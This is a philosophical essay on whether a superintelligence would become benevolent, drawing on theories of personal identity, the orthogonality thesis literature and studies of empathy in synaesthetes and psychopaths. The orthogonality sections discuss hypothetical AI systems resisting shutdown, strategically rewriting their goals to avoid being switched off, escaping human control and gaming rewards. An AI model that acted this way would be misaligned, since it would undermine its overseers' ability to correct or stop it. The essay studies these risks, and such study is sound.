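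Parfit said that losing his belief in a deep self made him feel closer to other people and less concerned about the rest of his own life. He took seriously both the extreme claim that reductionism leaves us no reason for special concern about our own futures and the moderate claim that it leaves us some reason. He also suggested that if great imprudence isn't irrational, we should call it wrong, because we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. That gives a reason to consider the pensioner, but only to someone who already has moral concern for others.

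Losing the belief in a lasting self doesn't seem to affect everyone as it affected Parfit. For *Death and the Self* (2018), the philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues surveyed Tibetan Buddhist monks and other groups. The monks denied that they had a lasting self, yet they reported more fear of death than any other group and were less willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. A survey can't establish whether they had fully absorbed the doctrine, and a monk might say that very few people do. Still, a person can evidently be sincere in denying that he has a lasting self without becoming any less attached to himself.

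Mark Johnston argued in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997) that someone who stops believing in a deep self need not become impartial. People cared about their own futures, and about their friends and families, long before any of them had a theory of persons. If that concern never depended on a deep self, finding that there is none doesn't undermine it. Parfit thought that if identity just consists in other facts, only those other facts can matter. Johnston objected that people also consist of particles, whose positions don't matter in themselves, so by the same reasoning nothing would matter. Parfit replied that the cases differ, because talk of identity is only another way of describing the connected events, whereas talk of pain is not just another way of describing particles. Even if Parfit is right, the connections remain, and they are far stronger within a life than between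 lives. Someone who cares about them will still have a good deal of special concern for his own future.

### One subject in every experience

Open individualism seems better suited to Pearce's purpose, since it implies that the cow's terror is Jane's own. Kolak argues for it mainly by challenging the supposed divisions between people. *Identity borders* (Kolak, 2004), a chapter of the same book, distinguishes borders from boundaries. Two people's different bodies and memories are real borders, but he argues that they need not separate one subject from another. Similarly, the Atlantic and the Pacific have different names and shores but are parts of one body of water.

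The chapter is meant to show that open individualism is possible, and arguments of this kind can't easily show more. In *Counting Subjects* (2008), Garrett Thomson accepted that Kolak raises problems for the ordinary view but denied that this leaves exactly one subject. Subjects might not be countable at all, in which case saying there is one is as mistaken as saying there are eight billion.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff gives more direct arguments. In *One Self* (1990), he imagines two exactly similar brains at opposite ends of a table, one of them yours. Electrodes feed both the same signals, so each has the experience of reading this page. A scientist then instantly swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other. Surely you haven't moved or become only three-quarters yourself. He swaps the remaining quarters one at a time, and you don't seem to change places at any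 step. But all of your brain is now at the other end of the table, just as if he had exchanged the two brains in one go, and in that case we would say that you had moved.

Zuboff finds it incredible that this difference in history could decide where you are. He concludes that there was only ever one experience and one subject, present in both brains, just as *Huckleberry Finn* is one novel however many copies exist. It would still be the same novel if someone cut two copies down the spine and swapped their first halves.

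A reductionist can accept every step of Zuboff's argument and draw a different conclusion. If there is no further fact about who someone is, then "Which end of the table am I at?" has no deep answer, and we needn't say that one subject is at both ends. Pearce in particular has reason to resist Zuboff's conclusion, because he takes an experience to be a physical event at a particular place and time. On that view, events in two brains are distinct, however similar they are, which fits empty individualism much better than open individualism.

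The exchange also covers only exact duplicates. To include people with different memories and feelings, Zuboff appeals to patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the brain's halves. He thinks such a patient has two separate fields of awareness, each of which seems to be the whole of the patient's experience. Zuboff says a statistical argument he found in 1983 finally convinced him. He reasons that if your existence had required one detailed pattern of memory or genes, it would be an enormous coincidence that yours was among the few patterns nature produced.

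The best-known version of the argument concerns conception. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one sperm out of about 200 million reached the egg, and the same is true of each of your parents. The chance of all three is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2\times 10^{8}}\right)^{3}=\frac{1}{8\times 10^{24}}$$

and that leaves out every earlier ancestor. If there is only one subject, you would have existed whichever sperm had won. Zuboff infers that your existence is overwhelming evidence for open individualism. Someone who began by thinking it a trillion to one against would end up thinking it eight trillion to one in favour.

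Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* describes the comparison Zuboff relies on. A hotel is full of sleepers, and the organisers play either a hard game, in which they wake one sleeper at random, or an easy game, in which they wake everyone. If there are 1,000 sleepers, you are 1,000 times more likely to be woken in the easy game. So if you wake up, you should favour the easy game by that factor.

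That reasoning works for the hotel because the sleepers were all there beforehand and each could have slept through. But before conception, there was no group of people who each might have missed being born. A reply to the LessWrong post *A brief proof that you are every conscious thing* makes a related objection, that the existence of a person called Joe is not evidence for either open or closed individualism. If "Joe" means the human who grew from a certain sperm and egg, his existence was equally unlikely on both views, because open individualism doesn't make that sperm more likely to fertilize the egg. If "Joe" means whoever is around to ask the question, his existence was equally likely on both. The huge ratio appears only if "I" names something that might never have had a body. Closed individualists who believe in souls waiting to be born face this problem, but others needn't accept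 that assumption.

Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the creator of Closer to Truth, raised a similar objection with Zuboff: only those who come to exist can wonder at their luck. Zuboff answered that this explains why someone exists but not why that someone is you. Kuhn still endorses the objection, though he admits he isn't comfortable with it. In *Finding Myself* (2025), which Closer to Truth excerpts, Zuboff extends the argument to physics. He thinks that finding yourself in a universe that permits life is less surprising if you would have existed in any such universe.

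### If the cow is Jane

Suppose that Zuboff and Kolak are right. The steps to altruism are then short:

1. There is one subject, so the cow's pain is mine as much as my own headache is.
2. Prudence requires me to care equally about all my experiences, apart from differences in strength.
3. So prudence requires me to care equally about everyone's experiences.

Zuboff draws this conclusion, saying that self-interest should extend to all conscious organisms. In *You Are Them* (2017), Magnus Vinding applies the idea to ethics. He argues that the ordinary belief in separate selves is mistaken, and that without it we should care about the suffering of all sentient beings, including other animals, as we care about our own. On this view, buying larger cages for ten thousand hens would be in a farmer's own interest, just as seeing a dentist is.

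Metaphysics doesn't establish the second step, that harming oneself is irrational. Hume denied that reason requires prudence, and he could still deny it after learning that he was the only subject. Smokers keep smoking even though they know they are harming themselves. If there is only one subject, a torturer is hurting himself, which is reckless, but it is irrational only if recklessness is a failure of reason.

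Kolak gives the example of a poor family asking a wealthy person for shelter. He says that their being the same subject does not by itself oblige the wealthy person to take them in. Whether the wealthy person should do so depends on a rational assessment of all the interests involved. He thinks such an assessment should replace talk of duties to others, since there are no others.

The larger difficulty is that experiences remain separate. Jane won't remember the slaughterhouse or dread it beforehand, and the cow will never taste the burger. Zuboff agrees, and uses this lack of integration to explain why people think they are separate. But Jane can restate her preference in his terms by saying that she cares only about experiences connected to her present one through memory and anticipation, even if all the others are hers too. This involves no false belief about the self. (The conjoined twins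 whose brains are linked suggest that technology might connect more experiences.) Pearce can still call her restriction arbitrary, but he could do that without the theory of identity, so the theory adds little to his argument.

### Who gets compensated

Theories of identity may matter more to how an impartial agent should trade one experience against another. Suppose an hour of pain at intensity 10 would prevent an hour at intensity 50. If both hours would be mine, I should accept the trade. If you would suffer the 10 so that I avoid the 50, many people think you have grounds to complain, because you get nothing in return.

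Under open individualism, you do get something in return, because you are also the person who avoids the 50. John Rawls's objection that utilitarians treat many lives as if they were one would then fail, because those lives would be one. But this reasoning permits too much. A surgeon could kill a healthy patient for her organs and say that she would be grateful because she is also the five people he saved.

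If empty individualism is true, nobody is ever compensated for suffering, even within a single life, because the subject who bears a smaller suffering is never the one who is spared a greater one. Parfit saw two ways to respond. We could give less weight to the demand for compensation, since the division between lives is less deep than we thought, and aim only to reduce total suffering. Or we could apply the demand within each life as well, in which case a child's misery at the dentist would need a justification other than the good teeth she will have at thirty.

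David Shoemaker, in *Disintegrated Persons and Distributive Principles* (2002), argued that a reductionist need not judge outcomes by total suffering. Psychological connectedness comes in degrees, both within a life and between lives. If connectedness is what matters, some distinctions among subjects still deserve respect, and adding up everyone's suffering ignores them. On this view, benefits to the child's future self can largely make up for her hour in the chair, but a stranger's relief can't.

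A utilitarian can reply that this has awkward implications in extreme cases. An old man with dementia, for example, has little connection with the person he was at forty, so the pleasures of his middle age would do little to make up for his misery now. Shoemaker could accept that, and perhaps he should. But the utilitarian can also ask why connection should affect how much a pain counts, when it hurts the man just as much either way. People who agree completely about what a self is still disagree about this, so a superintelligence with no false beliefs about selves would still have to answer the question.

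## Would a superintelligence discover morality and act on it?

Pearce expects a superintelligence to care about suffering because it would know how suffering feels. But a superintelligence might also become benevolent without feeling anything. Mathematicians worked out that there are infinitely many primes, and perhaps a superintelligence could similarly work out that caging hens is wrong, and then stop doing it. If so, even the unfeeling machines that Pearce calls zombies could be benevolent.

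People who doubt this usually appeal to the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at finding means to an end, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, agents with almost any combination of the two could exist in principle, including the paperclip maximiser and an equally intelligent saint.

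Bostrom writes that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with "more or less" any final goal. He qualifies the claim because there are exceptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

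*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the orthogonality thesis. The strong form holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal in any environment, while the weak form holds that more or less any such combination is possible in at least one environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong form.

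Their main counterexample is a paperclip maximiser that depends on its programmers. Suppose it will make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if they leave it running, but expects a 90% chance that they will switch it off when they see what it wants. It could rewrite itself, in a way they can check, to care equally about their wishes. They would then leave it on, and it would make half as many paperclips:

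- keep the goal: 0.1 × 1000 = 100
- change the goal: 1 × 500 = 500

So it really changes its goal, and when it later becomes strong enough to turn its programmers into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But it came to care about them only because they could inspect its goals and switch it off. Hens can't do either, so it would have no such reason to care about hens.

### What someone who denies it has to say

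Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. In theory no agent does this better, but no computer could carry out the calculation. Armstrong imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal, such as making paperclips, as effectively as possible. The machine would be a highly intelligent agent with that goal.

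Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that for some goals, no efficient agent can exist in the real world. Suppose, as Armstrong does, that a powerful being threatens to destroy humanity unless people design an efficient paperclip maximiser, and truthfully promises that nobody will ever switch it on. People would have no moral reason to refuse, but if such an agent is impossible, they would fail even with a million years and enormous resources. Neither reward-based training nor evolution could produce one, and a human society that badly wanted paperclips couldn't organise itself to make them efficiently. Armstrong rightly considers these claims extraordinarily strong.

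AIXI has no step at which it could drop a goal. Someone who thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that its goal isn't worth pursuing and drop it could deny that AIXI is intelligent, but, as with Clippy, that wouldn't make AIXI any less effective.

Armstrong is more cautious about machines that people could actually build. He argues that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals, but doesn't claim to prove that they could have any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he argues only against the extreme view that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals. Someone with a more moderate view could agree that all of Armstrong's agents are possible and still expect most superintelligences to be moral. Similarly, parents can raise a child to speak only Latin, as Montaigne's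 father did for a few years, but we can't infer from this what most children speak.

There is some reason to expect intelligence and morality to go together. Leonard Dung's philosophy paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Railton points to psychopaths, who have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If he is right, a machine that became good at learning would ordinarily acquire moral abilities too, and removing them might damage the rest of its intelligence.

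In a blog summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong's list of brilliant people with bad values includes two who did, the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller. Such supporters may have been rare, but many leading scientists in Germany were Jewish and had reasons to oppose the Nazis that were unrelated to intelligence. All these scientists also had human feelings and a human upbringing, so their record is weak evidence about machines that have neither.

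Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might improve a machine's behaviour. The machine might treat people well because doing so serves its other goals, because it has lasting benevolent dispositions, or because it has come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that without deliberate design, these are either insufficient or unlikely to arise.

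### Three conditions for a moral superintelligence

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what would have to be true for reasoning alone to make every superintelligence moral:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

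He calls these conditions realism, cognitivism and internalism, and the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". (Philosophers more often use "cognitivism" for the view that moral judgements express beliefs, which doesn't imply that anyone can find out which of those beliefs are true.)

A superintelligence might run an egg company and want only profit. If there are no moral truths, it can still learn that some moral codes forbid cages and others allow them, just as it can learn the rules of chess and draughts. But it won't find any fact about which code is correct.

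If there are moral truths but intelligence isn't enough to discover them, a superintelligence might reason faultlessly from mistaken premises. It could then become very confident in a false conclusion, such as that caging animals is permissible.

If a superintelligence can learn moral truths but isn't compelled to act on them, it will know that cages are wrong and keep buying them. Häggström needs a stronger claim than ordinary motivational internalism, since the machine could have some motivation to give up cages and still want profit more.

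Pearce also needs the moral truth to be impartial, because otherwise a superintelligence that met all three conditions would not care impartially. If the truth was that everyone should put their own family first, the superintelligence would be perfectly moral and Pearce would be wrong. A moral superintelligence might also be bad for humans. Häggström notes Bostrom's worry that if morality requires maximising pleasure, such a superintelligence might convert human brains into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

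Kant's ethics could meet the second and third conditions together, since he thought that a more rational being sees more clearly what is right and is better motivated to do it. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers contrasted this view, which implies that sufficiently rational machines may converge on morality, with Hume's view, which implies that a machine's values are independent of its intelligence.

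One modern argument of this kind comes from Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth held that any agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary, because it can't pursue anything without them. It must therefore claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant the same right to every other agent. Armstrong mentions that András Kornai proposed this argument as a starting point for the morality of AI.

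The argument's weak step is moving from needing something to having a right to it. A paperclip maximiser needs electricity and will do a great deal to get it, but it doesn't have to think that anyone owes it any. Even if the argument works, it applies only to agents, and Kant thought that we have no direct duties to animals. A machine that became moral in his sense might respect every rational being and still do nothing for caged hens.

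### Knowing what is right without wanting to do it

Dung argues that even strict internalism wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. A professor of ethics could publish excellent papers and give wise advice, but have no wish to behave well. A strict internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, but say that she isn't sincerely judging lying to be wrong when she calls it wrong. Perhaps she only means that other people call it wrong.

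Like this professor, a superintelligence might tell people that killing is wrong and then turn them into paperclips. The internalist would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung reasonably calls "not comforting".

An internalist could answer that this machine lacks some moral knowledge and so isn't fully superintelligent. This closely resembles Pearce's claim that Clippy doesn't really understand pain. On both views, knowing requires caring, but neither view explains how a machine that doesn't care would start to.

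Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence needn't be psychologically normal. It would presumably be rational in the sense of choosing effective means to its goals, but Kant and Hume would disagree about whether it must also be rational in a sense that includes morality.

Dung also thinks that current AI research gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get more of some reward, and programmers can choose almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points very competently without playing as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce a generally intelligent system, one that does nearly everything well.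 If only certain rewards can, general intelligence might restrict an agent's goals.

### Could a dangerous machine reconsider its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who fear superintelligence rely on two different notions of intelligence. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes stepping back from a task to consider what else is relevant. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. They accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage, but think that one with general intelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them.

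Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a program think it could work out that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. Their argument assumes that it could not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, and Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't.

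Häggström answers that the program can consider the thought that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. More intelligent people, for example, are less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the program is right to say that killing everyone isn't bad when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "leads to more suffering than pleasure", the program can agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care. The word would change the program's behaviour only if it meant something objective that compels every agent who understands it, and this requires all three of Häggström's conditions.

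Häggström also explains why such a machine would rarely revise its final goal. A paperclip maximiser would judge a new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and switching to protecting ecosystems would almost always mean fewer. He allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser switches.

Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison supports Häggström's view more than their own, because the general can be flexible about each battle by judging them all against a goal that stays the same, winning the war.

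However, people do seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are an obvious problem for this suggestion. His better reply is that humans and machines are very different, so a machine's goals could be independent of its reasoning even if ours aren't.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler question whether a rational machine would protect its goals at all. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to pursue any goal it has. If Clippy abandons its paperclip goal at noon, it no longer has any reason to make paperclips at one o'clock, so it isn't choosing bad means to its ends.

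This seems right about what instrumental rationality requires of agents in general. But the maximiser counts the paperclips that would be made after it changed its goal, so it would normally decide against changing it. Southan and her colleagues also give no reason to think that a machine that dropped its goal would adopt a moral one.

Häggström admits a circularity in his position. If a machine stopped maximising paperclips to pursue something worthier, he would say that maximising paperclips had never been its final goal. This reply assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is what his opponents deny.

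### Learning what one really wants

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to explain how a machine could improve its final goals by reasoning. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. Do staples count? Do paperclips count if they are 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that they snap when used? What if there is no paper left to clip? Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

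This leads to a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal because the old one fell short of some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

Petersen proposes that a superintelligence can aim for coherence, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a couple who want "a good holiday" may learn about places, notice that some of their wishes conflict, and end up with a much clearer idea of what they wanted. It is hard to say whether they found a means to an old goal or worked out a new one.

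Petersen sees the same process in a design for AI called value learning. The machine considers many possible goals $U_j$, estimates the probability $p_j$ that each is the right one, and ranks outcomes by the average:

$$V(x)=\sum_j p_j\,U_j(x)$$

Suppose a factory can make 1,000 flimsy paperclips or 600 sturdy ones. The machine gives a probability of 0.7 to the goal on which only sturdy paperclips count and 0.3 to the goal on which both kinds do:

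- flimsy: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1000 = 300
- sturdy: 0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 600 = 600

It makes the sturdy ones. As it learns more about why people want paperclips, its estimates change, and so does what it pursues.

Petersen gets from here to ethics by pointing out that a program can copy itself, merge memories and rewrite its personality, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same individual. What matters to the program is that its successors carry on its goals. By the same reasoning, it should see its human designers as predecessors whose goals it carries on. The designers in turn inherited goals from other people. Petersen thinks the program will find no sharp line between its goals and anyone else's, and will try to make all creatures' goals cohere. He says this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

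The argument about paperclips is good, but it supports less than Petersen needs. A machine that works out which paperclips its designers meant learns a fact about them, and it still needs a reason to care what they meant. In the value-learning design, the programmers supply that reason when they specify what makes a goal the right one, so Hume's dilemma arises again at that earlier stage.

The last steps are weaker. Two things can differ even when no sharp line separates them. There is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, but a toddler is still not an adult. Petersen concedes that a coherent Caligula, like the one Street describes, seems possible. And a machine that adopted people's goals might also adopt their partiality. Most people want cheap eggs more than they want happy hens, and a coherent version of their wishes could still keep hens in cages.

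Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to program exactly. If someone specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely, the machine would have nothing left to learn about its goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, partly because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true at once.

### Would reflective minds end up in the same place?

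Someone who doubts that there is one moral truth might still hope that intelligent agents would agree after enough reflection. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, considers how a machine's goals could change as it reflects, and where they could settle. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goals stay close to where they started. If the Tall Order is true, all machines end up with the same goals. There could also be several possible endpoints, with a machine's initial goals determining which one it reaches, or its goals might never settle.

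If a machine could settle on any of several final goals depending on where it started, its designers would have some influence over the result, but much less than if it kept whatever goal they gave it. They would need to find out which starting points lead to good final goals.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a similar question about future people in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They think reflection would reliably lead to a very good future only if most people arrived at the same views, those views were right, and people acted on them. They consider this unlikely, and see more promise in a future where some people converge on the right values and bargain with the rest.

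Agreement among superintelligences doesn't by itself show that any of them has found the truth about morality. Miller and colleagues describe a universe where superintelligences compete so fiercely that all the survivors have nearly the same goals. These goals help them survive by influencing one another, and nobody has discovered anything about morality. Convergence would be better evidence of moral truth if the agents started from very different goals, reasoned separately and gained nothing by agreeing.

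### What philosophers believe

The best figures on expert opinion come from an online survey that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. In late 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who either worked in departments in six mainly English-speaking countries or published in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The figures below are for those who accepted or leaned towards each view.

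| Question | For | Against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1% | 26.1% (anti-realism) | 11.8% |
| Motivational internalism | 41.0% | 39.3% (externalism) | 22.0% |

The figures for internalism come from 1,429 respondents and add up to more than 100% because people could endorse more than one answer. PhilPapers' results page, *Moral motivation*, lists 11.7% as undecided and 6.3% as finding the question too unclear to answer. Specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are, gave similar answers. Dung reports that 65.4% of them favoured realism, 41.2% internalism and 44.8% externalism.

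The survey shows that each view Häggström's conditions draw on has many supporters among people who have studied these questions, and that the profession is almost evenly divided over internalism. So finding moral realism absurd isn't enough reason to treat the orthogonality thesis as obvious. But the survey is much weaker evidence about which views are true. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't claim that their results are a guide to it.

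Multiplying the shares of philosophers who accept realism (62.1%) and internalism (41.0%) doesn't give the probability that both are true, because a view that 62% of philosophers hold doesn't necessarily have a 62% chance of being true. The product, about 25%, may not even be the share of philosophers who hold both views, since the answers may be related. If the same people had answered both questions, that share could be anywhere from 3.1% to 41.0%. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, in which case the share is below 25%.

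The survey also didn't ask about everything that matters here. Someone who wanted to estimate the chance that every superintelligence would reason its way to impartial concern would need to multiply four probabilities:

$$P(R)\times P(L\mid R)\times P(C\mid R,L)\times P(I\mid R,L,C)$$

Here $R$ is moral realism, $L$ is the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, $C$ is the claim that knowing this truth compels action, and $I$ is the claim that the moral truth requires impartial concern for all sentient beings. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier claims are true. Someone who put all four at 60% would get about 13% for the four together. The survey bears directly only on $R$. Its question about internalism doesn't settle $C$, because an internalist can think that moral motivation is often too weak to outweigh other motives.

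As for $I$, philosophers disagree even about Jane's lunch. In the same survey, 48.0% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat and other animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances, so they would let Jane order the hamburger. Another 26.5% would allow products such as milk and eggs but not meat, and 18.4% would allow neither. Some of those who permit meat may give a cow's interests full weight but think those interests are weak.

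## What studies of people show about understanding, feeling and helping

Pearce supports his argument by citing mirror-touch synaesthetes, who he thinks couldn't wantonly hurt anyone, and sociopaths, who can. Psychologists have studied both groups, though not to test his thesis.

Studies can show whether people care more as they come closer to feeling what someone else feels. If they do, Pearce has some support, though a trend among humans may not continue in minds very different from ours. No study of people can settle what an idealised mind would do. If someone understands another's pain fairly well and doesn't care, Pearce can say that a mind with full understanding would care. A critic can also say, when someone feels another's pain and rushes to help, that humans just happened to evolve that way.

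### Sharing a touch or a pain

When people watch somebody being touched or hurt, their brains respond in some of the areas that process their own sensations. Banissy and Ward (2013) explain in *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia* that most people don't feel anything as a result. But a mirror-touch synaesthete who sees someone stroke a stranger's cheek feels a stroke on her own.

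About 1.6% of people have mirror-touch synaesthesia, according to an estimate based on students. Feeling pain at the sight of an injury is much more common. *Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia* puts the figure at 30%. This challenges Pearce's view that sharing pain would make people incapable of wanton harm, because nearly a third of people would then be incapable even of eating hamburgers, which he counts as harm. He could reply that the shared pain is usually faint and brief.

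The evidence that mirror-touch synaesthetes are unusually empathetic began with a 2007 study of ten of them by Banissy and Ward. The ten synaesthetes scored higher than a control group on emotional reactivity (17.2 against 13.6), one of three subscales of the Empathy Quotient questionnaire. Their scores on the whole questionnaire were no different.

Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016), in *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, looked for the same effect in a larger sample. They compared 46 mirror-touch synaesthetes with 46 people without synaesthesia. Not everyone completed every test, but among those who did, the synaesthetes averaged 43.3 out of 80 on the questionnaire and the others 47.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The synaesthetes also scored slightly lower on emotional reactivity, and were no better at recognising emotions from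 photographs of faces or eyes.

This is better evidence than the 2007 result, but Baron-Cohen and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they felt, so some of their 46 may not have had the condition. Banissy and Ward had checked their synaesthetes with a reaction-time test, in which seeing a touch could interfere with a synaesthete's answers.

Pearce's argument depends on synaesthetes behaving more kindly, which a questionnaire can't establish. Ioumpa and colleagues tested this directly in 2019 with 18 women who mirrored touch or pain and a similar number who didn't. Each woman divided money between herself and another player, and the synaesthetes gave away more. This supports the motivation claim, that representing another's suffering as it feels moves a person to end it. But the sample was small, and sharing money with someone who isn't suffering is quite different from refusing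 to hurt someone.

The review *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* describes two explanations for why synaesthetes feel what they see, which could both be true. One is that the brain areas that process touch are overactive. The other is that synaesthetes don't distinguish sharply between themselves and other people, so they attribute other people's experiences to themselves. Someone who feels another person's pain as her own may want her own pain to stop, and the easiest way to stop it may be to look away.

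The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues showed in 1981 how much this possibility matters. They had 44 female students watch a woman called Elaine, who appeared to be receiving painful electric shocks, and then offered them the chance to take her place. If they refused, half could leave and the other half had to keep watching. Among those who learned that Elaine was unlike them, 64% took her place when they couldn't leave and 18% when they could. Among those who learned that she was like them, the figures were 82% and 91%.

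Some students who were distressed by Elaine's pain helped her only if they couldn't escape the sight of it. A superintelligence that could edit its own mind could always escape by switching off its distress instead of ending the pain. Pearce would say that it would then no longer be a full-spectrum superintelligence, but he needs to explain why it would want to remain one. The students who helped even when they could leave felt concern for Elaine as well as distress, because she resembled them.

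### Psychopaths who can feel when asked

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Pearce regards it as an extreme form of the egocentric bias that everyone has. He remarked on LessWrong that most of us would meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder if they covered how we treat other species. He thinks psychopaths fail to represent how their victims feel, whereas his critics think psychopaths understand those feelings well enough but don't care.

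*People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (University of Groningen, 2013) describes an experiment in which Harma Meffert and her colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls. The participants first watched films of people touching each other's hands in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. They then watched the films again while trying to feel what the people in them felt. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways so that the team could find the brain regions that process these experiences.

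The psychopathic group showed less activity in these regions than the controls did during the first viewing, but the difference was much smaller during the second. The offenders could apparently produce something like a normal response, but they did so only when asked.

Pearce could take this as support, because the callous men didn't ordinarily represent other people's feelings. His critics could say that the men lack interest rather than ability, since they can do it on request. Both may be right, because the men may not know what others feel precisely because they aren't interested. A superintelligence would represent everyone's feelings, so Pearce's thesis depends on whether doing so would make it kinder. Meffert's experiment didn't test this, since it measured brain activity and not whether the offenders became any kinder.

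It is also unclear whether the offenders felt anything. The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* interprets the result as a failure to spontaneously consider other people's feelings, but calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the evidence is purely neural. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (Shane and Groat, 2018) points out that the offenders might have been thinking harder about the other person's pain without sharing it.

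Shane and Groat therefore asked 67 people on probation or parole to look at unpleasant pictures and, on some trials, to make their emotional response as strong as they could. The fifteen who scored at least 30 out of 40 on the standard psychopathy checklist reacted less than the others when they simply watched. When they tried to react more, activity increased in brain regions associated with emotion, as it did in the others, and their own ratings of their feelings broadly matched the scans. This makes it more likely that psychopaths can really feel something when they try, although the study was about unpleasant emotion in general, not sympathy.

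Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) got a less hopeful result in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. They showed 121 male prisoners pictures of everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. When the 37 most psychopathic men imagined the accident happening to themselves, brain areas associated with pain responded at least as strongly as in the other prisoners. When they imagined it happening to someone else, several of these areas responded less than in the least psychopathic men. The result may differ from Meffert's because these prisoners were asked only to imagine the accident happening to somebody, not to feel with that person.

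These men evidently knew what a trapped finger felt like, at least when it was their own. Pearce can say that they failed to apply this knowledge to the other person, and the scans are consistent with that. But if so, knowing what a kind of pain is like isn't enough to make someone care about it in others, and Pearce also has to explain why a mind with that knowledge would apply it.

A few other areas responded more strongly in the psychopathic men when they imagined someone else in pain. One was the ventral striatum, which is active when people expect a reward. Decety and colleagues suggest that these men may have enjoyed the thought. If so, they would resemble the torturer who understands his victim's pain and enjoys it. But a scan is weak evidence of enjoyment, because one brain area can be active for many reasons. The correlation with the emotional side of psychopathy was also only 0.21,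 which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

A comparison with autism makes Pearce's reading harder to accept. In their published letter *Reply*, Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) discuss evidence that autistic people's brains also respond less than usual to others' experiences in some conditions, but fairly normally when the instructions encourage it. Autistic people aren't generally callous, so if the two groups share this pattern, it can't be what makes psychopaths cruel.

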